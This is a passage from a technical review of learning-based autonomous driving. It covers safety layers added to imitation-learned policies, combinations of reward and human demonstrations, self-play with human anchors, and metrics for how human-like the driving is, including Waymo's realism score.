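Without the safety layer, a policy that chooses among options does worse than GAIL because it has fewer actions available and has to finish each option it starts. Adding the layer raises success by 24 percentage points. That version both rules out unsafe options and interrupts options that become unsafe, so the experiment does not show how much each part contributes.

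The acceleration divergence is about 0.3 with or without the safety layer, so SHAIL's jerky driving comes from its options. Jamgochian and colleagues suggest that better controllers might therefore make SHAIL more human-like without making it less safe, but they did not test any.

SHAIL still collided in 35.6% of runs. The SHAIL paper concludes that the layer can guarantee that the car takes only safe and feasible actions, but that guarantee depends on how accurately the layer predicts what other cars will do. Assuming constant velocity is a poor choice at a roundabout, where the other cars are turning and often changing speed. Braking, the option that is always available, can also fail, for instance if the ego vehicle has already entered another car's path.

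The test also leaves out steering, because the car followed its recorded path, and it does not measure how SHAIL would handle an unfamiliar roundabout.

### A guarantee against the worst case

Geiger and Straehle replace SHAIL's single prediction with a worst-case check. Their policy, FAGIL, counts an action as safe only if the car could still avoid every collision afterwards, whatever the other drivers do within set limits on speed and acceleration. At each step, it works as follows:

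1. The network proposes a forward and a sideways acceleration.
2. A grid divides all possible accelerations into boxes.
3. For each box, the system calculates everywhere that the other cars could be at each future moment. It then checks whether the ego vehicle could escape by emergency braking or by an evasive manoeuvre.
4. If the proposal lies in a safe box, the car carries it out unchanged. Otherwise, the system moves it to the corresponding point in the nearest safe box.
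5. The system stores an escape manoeuvre. If it finds no safe box at the next step, the car carries out that manoeuvre.

Checking one action in a box can be enough to show that every action in the box is safe. Suppose changing the acceleration by 1 m/s² can change the smallest future clearance by at most 2 metres. If the action at the centre leaves 1 metre of clearance, every action within 0.5 m/s² of it is safe. A second version of the method checks only the corners of each box, but the motorway experiment does not strictly meet the conditions of that version's proof.

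The training method needs the policy to have an ordinary probability density, and moving a whole box preserves one. Moving each unsafe action to the nearest safe one would instead send many different proposals to exactly the same action at the edge of the safe set, and the policy would no longer have such a density. If the box from 1 to 2 m/s² is unsafe and the box from 0 to 1 is the nearest safe one, a proposal of 1.7 becomes 0.7. The density at 0.7 is then the network's original density at 0.7 plus its density at 1.7, plus its density at the matching point in any other unsafe box moved to the same place.

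If the car has a safe action at the start, it is guaranteed to stay safe for the whole planned period. That first action leaves an escape manoeuvre available. At every later step, the car either finds another safe action, with a new escape manoeuvre, or continues with the stored manoeuvre.

That conclusion holds only if other drivers stay within the assumed limits, the ego vehicle responds as the model predicts, and everyone else's position is known accurately. The guarantee would not cover a pedestrian hidden behind a van, for example. In the experiments, Geiger and Straehle discarded starting positions that were already unsafe. They also removed other cars once they were behind the ego vehicle. Had those cars remained, almost any motorway position could have counted as unsafe, because a driver behind could always ram the ego vehicle.

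### Training with the safety layer or adding it afterwards

Training a policy first and adding a safety layer later is simpler. *Deep Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in Generic Urban Scenarios* (Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka, 2019) does this with a cloned city-driving policy. Its safety controller draws an ellipse around each nearby vehicle and accounts for how fast the gap is closing. If the policy's command would be unsafe, the controller makes the smallest change to acceleration and steering that satisfies the safety condition.

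However, a safety layer added after training can take the car into situations the policy has never encountered. Geiger and Straehle give the example of a policy that occasionally drifts too close to the car ahead but has learned to drop back. If a new safety layer intervenes first and sends the car onto the hard shoulder, the car stays there for the rest of the drive, because the policy never encountered the hard shoulder in training.

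They proved that, in the worst case, the shortfall in imitation can grow with the square of the drive's length, as it can with cloning, if the developer adds the layer after training. If training includes the layer, the worst-case shortfall can grow only in proportion to the length. The proof assumes that the demonstrator always drives safely and that training brings the policy's state-action occupancy close to the human's.

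Their experiment used about 1,500 car tracks from a straight section of motorway in highD, with the other cars replaying their recordings. The error is the average distance from the human driver's position after four seconds. The policies in this table use the more flexible of the two networks they tried:

| Method | Crashed or left the road | Error after 4 s |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 11% | 1.22 m |
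| RAIL | 11% | 1.50 m |
| GAIL with the layer added afterwards | 0% | 1.72 m |
| FAGIL (centre check) | 0% | 1.68 m |

The layer eliminated crashes in both cases, but the error was almost half a metre larger than GAIL's. Training with the layer reduced the error by only four centimetres, so the large theoretical difference was barely visible in practice. A straight motorway may be too easy a test, since the layer has few ways to put the policy in an unfamiliar situation. The theory would matter more at a junction, where a single forced stop can put the car in a situation that no recorded driver faced.

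The method is hard to extend to such places. A grid with ten divisions for each of two accelerations has 100 boxes, but a planner that outputs 20 numbers would need 10²⁰ boxes. The worst-case assumption also restricts the car more in dense traffic. If the car waits until no approaching driver could hit it, even by accelerating as hard as possible, it may never enter a busy roundabout. People do enter, because they expect others to drive normally. Geiger and Straehle suggest assuming more reasonable behaviour from other drivers, which would give the car more room to move, but the guarantee would no longer hold when someone drove unreasonably.

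## Combining imitation with reinforcement learning

Recordings contain few near-crashes, so imitation alone seldom teaches a policy how to escape one. A safety layer can block the worst actions, but the policy still has to learn what to do instead. With reinforcement learning, it can safely practise thousands of near-crashes in a simulator, guided by a reward.

A reward alone leaves too much of the driving behavior unspecified. Cornelisse and colleagues point out that a policy rewarded only for reaching its destination safely may learn to drive there in reverse or on the wrong side of the road. Combining imitation with reinforcement learning makes it possible to use the reward to discourage crashes and recordings of human driving to teach habits that are hard to write down.

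### The weight between reward and imitation

Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, train a policy to maximise

E_policy[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)] + λ · E_human[log π(a|s)].

The first part is the total reward R that the policy collects in the simulator, with later rewards counting for less. The second is the behaviour-cloning objective, which rises as the policy assigns more probability to the actions people took. The weight λ sets how much reward the policy gives up to stay close to those actions.

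Suppose a car is waiting to enter a roundabout, and half the recorded drivers in its position pushed in while half waited. Pushing in is worth 0 and waiting is worth 1. The car could also dart through a narrow gap on the wrong side, which no human did but which is worth 1.5 because it saves time. The formula then gives these probabilities:

| λ | Push in | Wait | Dart through the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
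| 10 | 48% | 52% | 0% |
| 1 | 29% | 71% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 3% | 10% | 87% |

A large λ makes the policy copy human drivers closely, including their bad habits, while a small λ lets it exploit omissions in the reward. If the recorded drivers sometimes cut in front of other cars, the policy never completely stops doing so, because log π falls towards minus infinity as the probability of a recorded action approaches zero. The right λ also depends on the size of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving λ.

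### City driving, sorted by difficulty

Lu and colleagues, most of them at Waymo, tested this objective on more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco. Their reward is zero while the car is at least a metre from other vehicles and from the road edge, and falls below zero as it gets closer to either. It does not reward progress, so the car learns to move only from the imitation term.

They sorted ten-second scenes with a classifier that predicts whether an existing Waymo planner would crash or nearly crash in them. The policies below trained on the hardest 10% of scenes. A policy fails if it collides or leaves the road. The other road users repeat their recorded movements. MGAIL is a version of GAIL that differentiates through the simulator, as the Waymo method described earlier does.

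| Training | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, hardest 10% | Failures, all scenes | Distance covered, relative to the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 5.8% | 3.5% | 3.6% | 98% |
| MGAIL | 4.2% | 2.6% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Reward only | 4.3% | 4.1% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Reward and cloning | 2.6% | 2.0% | 2.8% | 88% |

On the hardest scenes, the combined policy failed 38% less often than MGAIL. MGAIL did slightly better on the full range of scenes, but the difference is within the variation between training runs. This fits the idea that a reward helps most where demonstrations are scarce. Cloning got much worse when Lu and colleagues trained it on only the hardest 1% of scenes. Its failure rate on those scenes rose to 7.7%, while the combined policy's rose to 3.6%.

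Some of the combined policy's safety may have come from driving less. It covered 88% of the human's distance, and a car that makes less progress encounters fewer conflicts. Adding a small reward for progress recovered much of the missing distance without a major loss of safety, but a large reward made the car less safe.

Hanging back also causes collisions in replayed traffic. Lu and colleagues classified 40 failures each from the two best methods, the combined policy and MGAIL. In 15 of the combined policy's failures and 6 of MGAIL's, a replayed road user hit the car after it had departed from the recording. MGAIL clipped objects or left the road more often (24 failures against 10), perhaps because a small scrape barely changes how human a drive looks.

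### When safety and imitation conflict

*Exploring the trade off between human driving imitation and safety* (Koeberle, Sabatini and colleagues, 2022) measures this trade-off on a German roundabout from the INTERACTION dataset. Its policies control only the car's speed along a fixed path. Some learned from GAIL's discriminator, some from a hand-written reward that penalises collisions and adds a small bonus for speed, and the rest from both.

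Training on the sum of the safety and imitation rewards can stall progress on one of them. Suppose a network has two adjustable numbers. The safety reward rises fastest when they change in the direction (1, 0), and the imitation reward when they change in the direction (−1, 1). These directions add up to (0, 1), which doesn't improve safety. Koeberle and colleagues' method, MOPPO, removes from each direction the part that opposes the other. That leaves (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1), and their sum, (0.5, 1.5), improves both rewards.

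The policies were tested on 128 scenes of 15 seconds, first with replayed traffic and then with cars driven by an extended version of the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). "Mixed" policies were trained in both kinds of traffic, and the others only in replayed traffic. The error is the average distance from the recorded driver.

| Training | Collided, replay | Error, replay | Collided, reactive traffic |
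|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 40% | 4.66 m | 78% |
| Hand-written reward | 17% | 8.13 m | 40% |
| Both, added together | 32% | 6.11 m | 77% |
| Both, with MOPPO | 28% | 4.60 m | 66% |
| Hand-written reward, mixed | 17% | 6.38 m | 21% |
| Both, with MOPPO, mixed | 10% | 4.65 m | 32% |

GAIL stayed closer to the human than the policy with the hand-written reward did, but crashed more than twice as often. MOPPO matched GAIL's error with fewer crashes, and training in mixed traffic improved it further. In replay, the MOPPO policy trained in mixed traffic had lower error and fewer crashes than the reward-only policies, so the trade-off between the two is not fixed. But when the other cars reacted, the reward-only policy trained in mixed traffic was safer, with a crash rate of 21% against MOPPO's 32%, and all the policies crashed far too often for a real car.

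### Self-play with 30 minutes of human driving

Lu and colleagues used millions of recorded scenes. Cornelisse and colleagues asked how little human driving would do if the policy learned most of its skill in self-play. Their method, "spiced self-play", works as follows:

1. Clone a policy from a small set of recordings, such as 200 nine-second drives, or 30 minutes in total. They use only the path of Waymo's own car, under a human driver.
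2. Freeze this cloned policy, which they call the anchor.
3. Train a new policy from scratch in self-play. It earns +1 for reaching its goal and −1 for a collision or for leaving the road, and pays a penalty for departing from the anchor.

The loss is

L = L_PPO + λ · E_policy[KL(τ ‖ π)], with KL(τ ‖ π) = Σₐ τ(a|o) · log[τ(a|o) / π(a|o)].

L_PPO is the usual loss for proximal policy optimisation, τ is the anchor, o is what the car observes, and λ is 0.075. Because the anchor never changes, reducing this penalty amounts to raising the average of log π over the anchor's actions, much like Lu and colleagues' imitation term. Lu and colleagues compute their term in recorded situations, whereas an anchor can supply action probabilities in any situation, including those that the new policy's mistakes lead to.

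Training runs for 20 billion steps, equivalent to about 63 years of driving, and takes 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. In the main test, the policy drives one car through 10,000 unseen Waymo scenes while all other road users follow their recorded paths. The table compares it with SMART, the token-based traffic model. The SMART results are without CAT-K fine-tuning when the model is trained on 30 minutes of data, and with it when the model is trained on the full dataset.

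| Training | Human driving used | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| Self-play with anchor | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with anchor | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| SMART | 30 minutes | 12.5% | 17.9% | 16.8% |
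| SMART | Full Waymo set (52 days) | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% |

Adding 30 minutes of human driving to self-play cuts at-fault collisions by two thirds, to less than half of SMART's rate. However, the car leaves the road more than twice as often as with self-play alone, which offsets part of the gain.

The anchor drives badly on its own. When the 30-minute anchor controls every vehicle, it reaches its goal without a collision or road departure only 28% of the time, compared with 97% for the policy trained with it. The skill therefore comes mainly from self-play, and the anchor mainly changes the driving style. Policies trained without the anchor finish in 38 steps on average and drive through narrow gaps. Those trained with it take 64 steps, keep longer following distances and give way more at junctions.

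The haste follows from the reward. Each step of delay reduces the value of reaching the goal by 1%, so arriving after 38 steps is worth 0.68 and arriving after 64 is worth 0.53. Hurrying would therefore increase the expected reward even if it added a risk of nearly one in ten of a crash that kept the car from its goal, a risk no human driver would accept.

The anchor makes crashes milder as well as rarer. Cornelisse and colleagues estimated how much each at-fault collision would change the car's velocity, a common predictor of injury. With the anchor, the average change fell from 2.10 to 1.78 m/s and the largest from 14.80 to 7.36 m/s. The share of these collisions with a change above 15 mph, where the risk of serious injury rises sharply, fell from 23.3% to 2.0%. Because collisions are also rarer, 10,000 scenes would produce roughly one such crash instead of about 50.

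SMART still drives more like a person than the self-play policies do, by Waymo's realism score. It scores 0.755, compared with 0.725 for self-play with the 30-minute anchor and 0.680 for self-play alone. Using more human data for the anchor did not raise the anchored policy's score further.

Its safety lead over SMART nearly disappears in difficult traffic. On the 200 scenes where the recorded car's path crossed the most other paths, policies with anchors from 30 minutes or more of driving had at-fault collisions in 2.1–2.8% of runs, against 2.7% for SMART. The policy with the 30-minute anchor had a slightly higher overall collision rate than SMART (6.0% against 5.4%). Cornelisse and colleagues write that their policies keep the same margin over SMART on these scenes, but their figures don't support this. The policies do keep their advantage over self-play alone, whose best versions had at-fault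 collisions in 4–5% of runs.

The method also needs more recorded traffic than the figure of 30 minutes suggests. Self-play took its road maps, starting positions and goals from 50,000 Waymo scenes, and each goal is where a recorded road user ended up. With only 10 scenes and the same anchor, the at-fault rate was 14%. Such data is cheaper than good demonstrations but still has to be recorded.

Cornelisse and colleagues use replayed people and IDM cars as stand-ins for human drivers, and say that how far their results transfer to real roads remains an open question. Training against replayed traffic in particular leads policies to specialise in it. Policies trained directly against it had at-fault collisions in only 0.2–0.3% of runs with replayed traffic, the best result in the study, but in 0.8–1.2% of runs with copies of themselves.

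### Learning without human demonstrations

GIGAFLOW, the system in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, 2025), uses no human driving data. Its policy learned from 1.6 billion kilometres of self-play, in a simulator that produces 42 years of driving per hour on one eight-GPU machine. The policy set records on three benchmarks, including a score of 93.8 on nuPlan with reactive traffic, and averaged 17.5 years of simulated driving between incidents.

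Human knowledge still enters through the design of the training. Cornelisse and colleagues criticise GIGAFLOW for needing nine individually tuned reward terms, plus random variation in how the simulated cars behave. Its results are also hard to reproduce. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) reports that policies trained on similar principles for the Estonian city of Tartu performed worse than GIGAFLOW. They ignored stop signs, exploited the reward at traffic lights and relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate. Self-play naturally encourages this reliance, because the other vehicles are driven by copies of the policy and yield when it expects them to.

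More varied training may reduce the need for an anchor. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) trains self-play policies on real road maps with rule-based cars, jaywalkers, roadworks and crashed vehicles, and randomly varies the reward and the cars' handling. On one set of Waymo scenes, its simulated vehicles scored 0.740 for realism, almost equal to the 0.741 of *SPACeR* (2025), which anchors self-play to a large model of human driving. *TerraZero*'s vehicles also collided less often (0.6% against 3.6%). The imitation-trained CAT-K scored 0.766 and collided in 6.0% of cases. The anchor still made a clear difference for pedestrians and cyclists, whose realism scores were 0.729 in *SPACeR* and 0.688 in *TerraZero*.

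*DriveZero* (2026), from the carmaker Xiaomi, reports a policy that beats recorded human drivers. The policy, DriveRL, starts from random settings and trains in 922,703 scenes from nuPlan, mostly among replayed and IDM traffic. The recordings supply the starting scenes and goal points, but DriveRL never trains on the human's actions. At each step it earns

reward = h + (1 − d) · (g + q₁q₂…q₆ / 110),

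where h is a penalty for a serious event such as a crash, d is 1 if that event ends the run and 0 otherwise, and g is a bonus for reaching the goal. The six q values rate safety, rule-following and comfort between 0 and 1. Multiplying them means that smooth driving can't make up for tailgating.

With replayed traffic, DriveRL scored higher than the human recording on all three nuPlan test sets (95.2 to 93.5, 90.0 to 86.0 and 94.5 to 94.0). With reactive traffic it led by 14 to 20 points, but that comparison is less meaningful because the recording cannot respond to the traffic around it. nuPlan's score combines safety with progress, comfort and rule-following, so a higher score does not necessarily mean fewer crashes.

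The same problem is easier to see in Xiaomi's camera-based planner, which learned from DriveRL's drives. It beat the human driver on NAVSIM:

| NAVSIM component | Human driver | Camera-based planner |
|---|---|---|
| No collision | 100 | 99.2 |
| Stays on drivable area | 100 | 99.4 |
| Time to collision | 100 | 97.3 |
| Progress | 87.5 | 92.5 |
| Overall | 94.8 | 95.3 |

The planner scored worse than the human on every safety component but higher overall because it made more progress. Xiaomi's examples show it moving off where the human hesitated on an apparently clear road.

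Imitation still has a role here. The camera-based planner imitates DriveRL, and *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) uses DAgger in the same way, with a policy trained on object positions as the expert. But DriveRL's drives alone were no better for training than human drives. A smaller version of the planner scored 93.6 on NAVSIM when trained on DriveRL's drives and 93.9 when trained on human drives. The score reached 94.4 only when the researchers also ran DriveRL toward other goals from the same starting points, which recordings of human drives cannot provide.

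Xiaomi has also run DriveRL on a small fleet in real traffic, and published a video but no safety figures. The team enabled self-play for the road version because rule-based and replayed cars don't respond like real drivers.

### How much should come from people?

Realism is an argument for treating imitation as the main source of skill. Imitation-trained models score highest on realism in the comparisons by Cornelisse and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues, and driving recordings contain conventions that nobody has managed to specify in a reward. RAD-2 follows this approach, adding reinforcement learning after imitation.

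The case for a light constraint is that simulated practice is cheap and covers dangerous situations that people rarely record. In the self-play comparisons, policies trained with little or no human data had lower collision rates than models trained on the whole Waymo dataset. Cornelisse and colleagues conclude that human data may work best as a constraint that keeps the policy's conventions compatible with people's. Their results support this for ordinary traffic, provided that the developer has a fast simulator and many recorded scenes to start from.

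Whether the anchor is necessary depends on how real drivers react to a car that drives in unfamiliar ways, which most of these tests cannot measure. A replayed driver does not brake or swerve in response to a car darting through a gap, so the manoeuvre counts against the policy only if the two vehicles touch. On a real road, the other driver might brake hard and be hit from behind.

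## Measuring how human-like the driving is

To judge whether other road users would find a policy's driving familiar, a developer first has to choose which human drivers to compare it with. That choice determines which measures make sense.

### Which human driver?

Suppose half the drivers on a motorway stay one second behind the car ahead, and the other half stay three seconds behind. A policy could copy the average and stay two seconds behind. This is harmless on a motorway, even if nobody in the recordings drives that way. But at a roundabout, where some drivers go and others wait, averaging the two can cause a crash.

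A policy could instead copy the full range of human driving, leaving a one-second gap to the car ahead on half its trips and a three-second gap on the rest. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) defines realistic traffic as traffic that matches the full distribution of human behaviour. Simulated traffic needs this range because the car under test will meet both drivers who follow closely and drivers who leave more room. The argument is weaker for the car itself, since few passengers would want it to tailgate on randomly chosen trips.

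A third target is the style of one person, such as the car's owner. This is harder to measure because driving also depends on the road and traffic. For example, anyone recorded on an empty motorway leaves large gaps, whatever their preference. Lu, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents*, rate each recorded road user on safety, road-keeping, speed and acceleration, then subtract a baseline for the scene. The result should reflect the driver more than the scene, though they don't claim it reveals the driver's true preferences.

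The last target is driving that others find predictable. *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, by Cornelisse, describes human-likeness as "blending in", meaning that the policy behaves in a way that is statistically consistent with human drivers. Cornelisse, whose self-play study used 30 minutes of human driving, assumes that a policy that blends in will coordinate better with people on real roads. But a policy can be predictable without blending in. A car that always leaves a three-second gap and never reverses a decision may be easier to predict than any person.

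### Should the car drive like a person at all?

The main argument for human-likeness is that people predict what other cars will do from their experience of human drivers. A driver waiting to pull out guesses whether the approaching car will slow down, and a driver following a car through a green light expects it to keep going and may hit it if it stops. Passengers also have expectations about how firmly a car should brake. These are good reasons to copy human driving in ordinary traffic, but only the parts that other people can see or feel.

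Human-likeness matters even more for the simulated drivers used in testing. Montali and colleagues note that replayed cars seem far too aggressive and IDM cars too accommodating, so a planner tested against only one kind faces unrealistic driving.

However, people also speed, tailgate and look at their phones. Montali and colleagues point out that distracted drivers are part of everyday traffic, so a realistic simulation should include them, but the automated car itself should not drive like them. An automated car can also watch every direction at once, and copying a person's lapses of attention would waste that advantage. In an emergency, the more useful comparison is with a reference driver, a model of how a competent person would respond.

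### Distance from the recorded path

The simplest measure is the average displacement error, the mean distance between where the policy's car was and where the human was at the same moment:

ADE = (1/T) Σₜ ‖x̂ₜ − xₜ‖.

Here xₜ is the human's position at step t, x̂ₜ is the policy's, and T is the number of steps. A related measure, the final displacement error, uses only the last step. Kuefler and colleagues used a version that works for any quantity v at a chosen time H:

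RWSE = √[(1/mn) Σᵢ Σⱼ (vᵢ − v̂ᵢⱼ)²],

where m is the number of recordings and n = 20 is the number of simulated runs for each. Applied to position within the lane, it gave an error of about 0.5 for the rule-based controller at every time they checked. The controller kept to the centre of the lane, and people often do not.

Displacement takes little computation and is useful for finding faults, especially when split by direction. Cornelisse and colleagues separated the error along the direction of travel from the error across it. For self-play alone, these were 13.3 and 2.4 metres, so the policy was taking roughly the human's route but at the wrong pace. A single average would have hidden this. With the 30-minute anchor, the errors fell to 5.6 and 1.3 metres.

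Displacement can penalize human-like driving because each scene has only one recording. If the recorded driver entered a roundabout and the policy waits, the policy gets a large error, even if half of all drivers would have waited. The human may also have responded to something the policy could not foresee. *TreeIRL* (Tomov, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a traffic light turning green, and gives less weight to errors later in the plan when training its planner.

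Some benchmarks simulate each scene many times and report only the smallest error, so a policy needs just one run close to the recording to score well. This penalises varied behaviour less, but it leaves out how bad the other runs are. These four entries to Waymo's 2023 challenge, each with 32 runs per scene, show that the measures can rank policies differently. A higher realism score is better.

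| Entry | Average error | Smallest error | Realism score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant speed and direction | 7.9 m | 7.9 m | 0.287 |
| Wayformer, one prediction repeated 32 times | 2.5 m | 2.5 m | 0.575 |
| MTR+++ | 2.1 m | 1.7 m | 0.608 |
| MVTE | 3.9 m | 1.7 m | 0.645 |

MVTE, the most realistic entry, had nearly twice the average error of MTR+++. MVTE uses several versions of a model to make its runs more varied, and every run that differs from the recording adds to the average error.

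Displacement error can also conflict with safety. In *Apollo World*, reinforcement learning cut the simulated drivers' collision rate from 1.51% to 0.60% but raised their displacement error from 0.74 to 0.78 metres. Displacement error is a poor training target as well. In *RLFTSim*, rewarding SMART for a small displacement error left realism unchanged and slightly raised the smallest error, from 1.30 to 1.32 metres. The paper's explanation is that once a simulated car is in a dangerous situation, abruptly returning to the recorded path may not be the most realistic response.

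### Comparing distributions

Instead of matching moments one by one, a developer can compare how often the policy and people do each thing. Suppose the actions at a junction fall into three groups:

| | Brake | Hold speed | Accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, p | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Policy, q | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Midpoint, m | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

If braking always means −2 m/s² and accelerating always means +2 m/s², the average acceleration is zero for both. Yet the policy brakes twice as often as people do. The Jensen-Shannon divergence picks up the difference by comparing each distribution with the midpoint:

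JSD = ½ Σ p·log(p/m) + ½ Σ q·log(q/m).

The first sum is 0.4·log(0.2/0.3) + 0.6·log(0.6/0.4) = 0.081. The second is 0.8·log(0.4/0.3) + 0.2·log(0.2/0.4) = 0.092. Averaging the two gives a divergence of about 0.086 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. The divergence ranges from 0 for identical distributions to log 2, or about 0.693, for distributions with no overlap.

The result depends on choices that papers don't always state. The same divergence is 0.125 with base-2 logarithms, and some software returns the square root, which is 0.29 with natural logarithms. Merging "hold" and "accelerate" into "not braking" lowers the divergence to 0.024, although the driving is the same. The divergence between two halves of the human recordings is a useful reference point, since no policy can be expected to do much better than that.

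Kuefler and colleagues used the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares the two distributions directly and can become infinite if one driver never does something the other sometimes does. *REARL* (2026) compares speeds using the Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 to 1 and would be 0.30 in this example. The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other, which here is 0.8 m/s². It is the only one of these measures that would increase if the policy's extra braking were at 8 m/s² instead of 2.

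Studies usually compare speed, acceleration and jerk, because passengers feel the last two directly. Kuefler and colleagues added turn rate and the inverse of time to collision. Time to collision is the gap to another vehicle divided by the speed at which the gap is closing, so a 20-metre gap closing at 5 m/s gives four seconds. The inverse is easier to plot in a histogram because it falls to zero when the gap stops closing, whereas time to collision becomes infinite.

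None of these divergences measures whether the policy acts at the right moment. Kuefler and colleagues' baseline, a fixed normal distribution that ignored its surroundings, matched the human distributions very well on everything except jerk, but it drove straight on and often crashed. Montali and colleagues also found that comparing speed and jerk over a whole dataset did little to separate good models from bad ones. A large divergence is therefore more informative than a small one. For example, SHAIL's high acceleration divergence reflected real jerks caused by its fixed options.

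### Counting manoeuvres and timing them

Rates of whole manoeuvres are easier to interpret. Kuefler and colleagues counted lane changes per ten-second run and how often the car braked harder than 3 m/s². *REARL* also reports lane changes, along with the average time gap between a car and the one it follows.

A policy that brakes hard less often than people do also departs from human driving, even if that seems like an improvement. For example, Kuefler and colleagues' GAIL policy with memory rarely braked hard. It may act early enough to avoid hard braking, or it may fail to respond to danger, and the hard-braking rate alone is not enough to tell which.

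Measuring rare manoeuvres also takes a lot of driving. If people brake hard in 1% of ten-second runs, a test of 1,000 runs should contain about ten cases, but chance alone could make the count five or sixteen. The developer must smooth the human and simulated tracks in the same way, because different smoothing can remove hard braking from one set and leave it in the other.

Timing captures some of what rates and distributions miss. Tomov and colleagues measure how much later than the human their car starts to brake or accelerate, and the largest difference in speed as a fraction of the human's top speed. When a replayed car hits theirs from behind, they treat the crash mainly as a sign that their car is slower than the human was, rather than as a safety failure.

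Any single number for driving style can mislead if nobody watches the resulting traffic. Lu, Zhu and Wang built simulated drivers with a setting that penalises high speed. In an early version, 76% of road users were standing still, yet this version seemed to respond to the setting six times as strongly as the final one, which kept 95% of the recorded speed.

### Waymo's realism score

The Sim Agents Challenge combines many of these comparisons into one number. Entrants get about one second of recorded traffic and a map, and simulate the next eight seconds 32 times, with up to 128 road users in each scene. Scoring works as follows:

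1. For each road user and each feature, such as speed, sort the simulated values into a histogram.
2. Look up the probability that the histogram assigns to the recorded value at each moment.
3. Combine these probabilities over time with a geometric mean, exp[(1/T) Σₜ log pₜ].
4. Take a weighted average over the features, then average over road users and scenes.

If the histogram assigns a probability of 0.5 to the human's speed for half the time and 0.125 for the other half, the speed score is √(0.5 × 0.125) = 0.25.

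Even a perfect copy cannot reach 1, because the histogram pools values from all moments. Suppose a recorded car stands still for four seconds and then drives at a steady 10 m/s for four more. A model that reproduces this exactly in all 32 of its simulations puts half its speed values in each of two bins, so it scores 0.5 for speed.

Waymo's *Sim Agents* page lists ten features in three groups. Motion covers speed, acceleration and their equivalents for turning. Interaction covers collisions, distance to the nearest object and time to collision. The map group covers distance to the road edge, leaving the road and, since 2025, running red lights. Lu, Zhu and Wang published these leaderboard scores in July 2026:

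| Model | Motion | Interaction | Map | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant speed and direction | 0.225 | 0.433 | 0.454 | 0.3985 |
| Lu, Zhu and Wang's model | 0.473 | 0.748 | 0.809 | 0.7145 |
| VBD | 0.417 | 0.782 | 0.814 | 0.7200 |
| TrajTok | 0.489 | 0.812 | 0.921 | 0.7852 |
| SMART-R1 | 0.494 | 0.811 | 0.919 | 0.7855 |
| Recording replayed | 0.557 | 0.858 | 0.959 | 0.8330 |

The overall scores are consistent with weights of 20% for motion, 45% for interaction and 35% for the map. With these weights, the useful range runs from about 0.40 to 0.83, and SMART-R1's score is 89% of the way up it. Its lead of 0.0003 over TrajTok is too small to be meaningful, because *RLFTSim* reports standard errors of about that size for similar models. Lu, Zhu and Wang's entry generates 128 candidates and selects among them, so its score reflects the selection step as well as the model.

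Scores from different years should not be compared in the same table. The apparent record of 0.7867 in *RLFTSim* comes from a comparison made on the assumption that no model loses points for running red lights. TrajTok scores 0.7861 on the same basis. According to Waymo's *Challenges* page, the company is holding no formal contest in 2026, though the leaderboards remain open.

Because the score compares distributions, it can detect unnatural driving that a list of pass-or-fail checks would miss, and *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) prefers it to nuPlan's metrics for this reason. The comfort check that Tomov and colleagues used in nuPlan accepts accelerations between −4.05 and 2.40 m/s² and forward jerk up to 4.13 m/s³. A car's acceleration could swing from +2 to −2 m/s² and back every two seconds and still pass this check, although no person drives that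 way.

The score also rewards variety. In Montali and colleagues' tests, a model that produced 32 different futures scored 11% higher than the same model repeating its best guess.

Cornelisse criticizes the score for mixing human-likeness with safety and handling safety badly. Collisions and leaving the road now make up half of the score. In 5,000 randomly chosen Waymo scenes, 4.2% of the recorded trajectories appeared to contain a collision and 16.3% appeared to leave the road. Nearly all the collisions must be labelling errors, such as boxes drawn slightly too large, yet a policy gains points by reproducing them. Cornelisse took the human trajectories, erased every collision and road departure from the record, and scored the result as if it came from a policy. It got 0.72, which would have ranked 35th of 36 on the leaderboard.

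The score is also insensitive to how bad a failure is. Cornelisse added one collision to each of 32 otherwise perfect runs, and the score fell from 0.82 to 0.57, but adding a collision at every moment of a single run barely changed the score. The score does not depend on when events occur either, so accelerating hard at the start of a run counts the same as at the end.

The challenge does not score some road users. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) points out that it favours those with long, complete recordings, and adds a count of abnormal events among all moving road users.

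These faults matter more when developers use the score to judge a policy for a real car, as the self-play studies do, than when they use it to compare models of traffic, as Waymo intended. For example, SMART had the highest realism score but more at-fault collisions than the anchored policies.

### Asking people

Numerical measures use only the features someone chose to include, but a passenger can notice that a car hesitates oddly without being able to say which feature is wrong.

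In a Turing-style test, passengers or observers guess whether a human or a computer is driving. Experimenters have to hide who is driving, for instance by screening off the driver's hands and using the same route and car for both. They also have to include real human drives for comparison. If passengers say "human" after 80% of the automated rides but 95% of the human ones, the automated driving still seems less human than the real thing.

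Small tests of this kind can wrongly suggest that a policy is indistinguishable from a person. If 40 passengers each judge one ride and 26 are right, their 65% accuracy is compatible with guessing. Reliably detecting a true accuracy of 55% would take nearly 800 independent judgements. "Passengers could not tell the difference" is therefore a weak finding unless the report gives the number of judgements and the range of accuracies consistent with the data.

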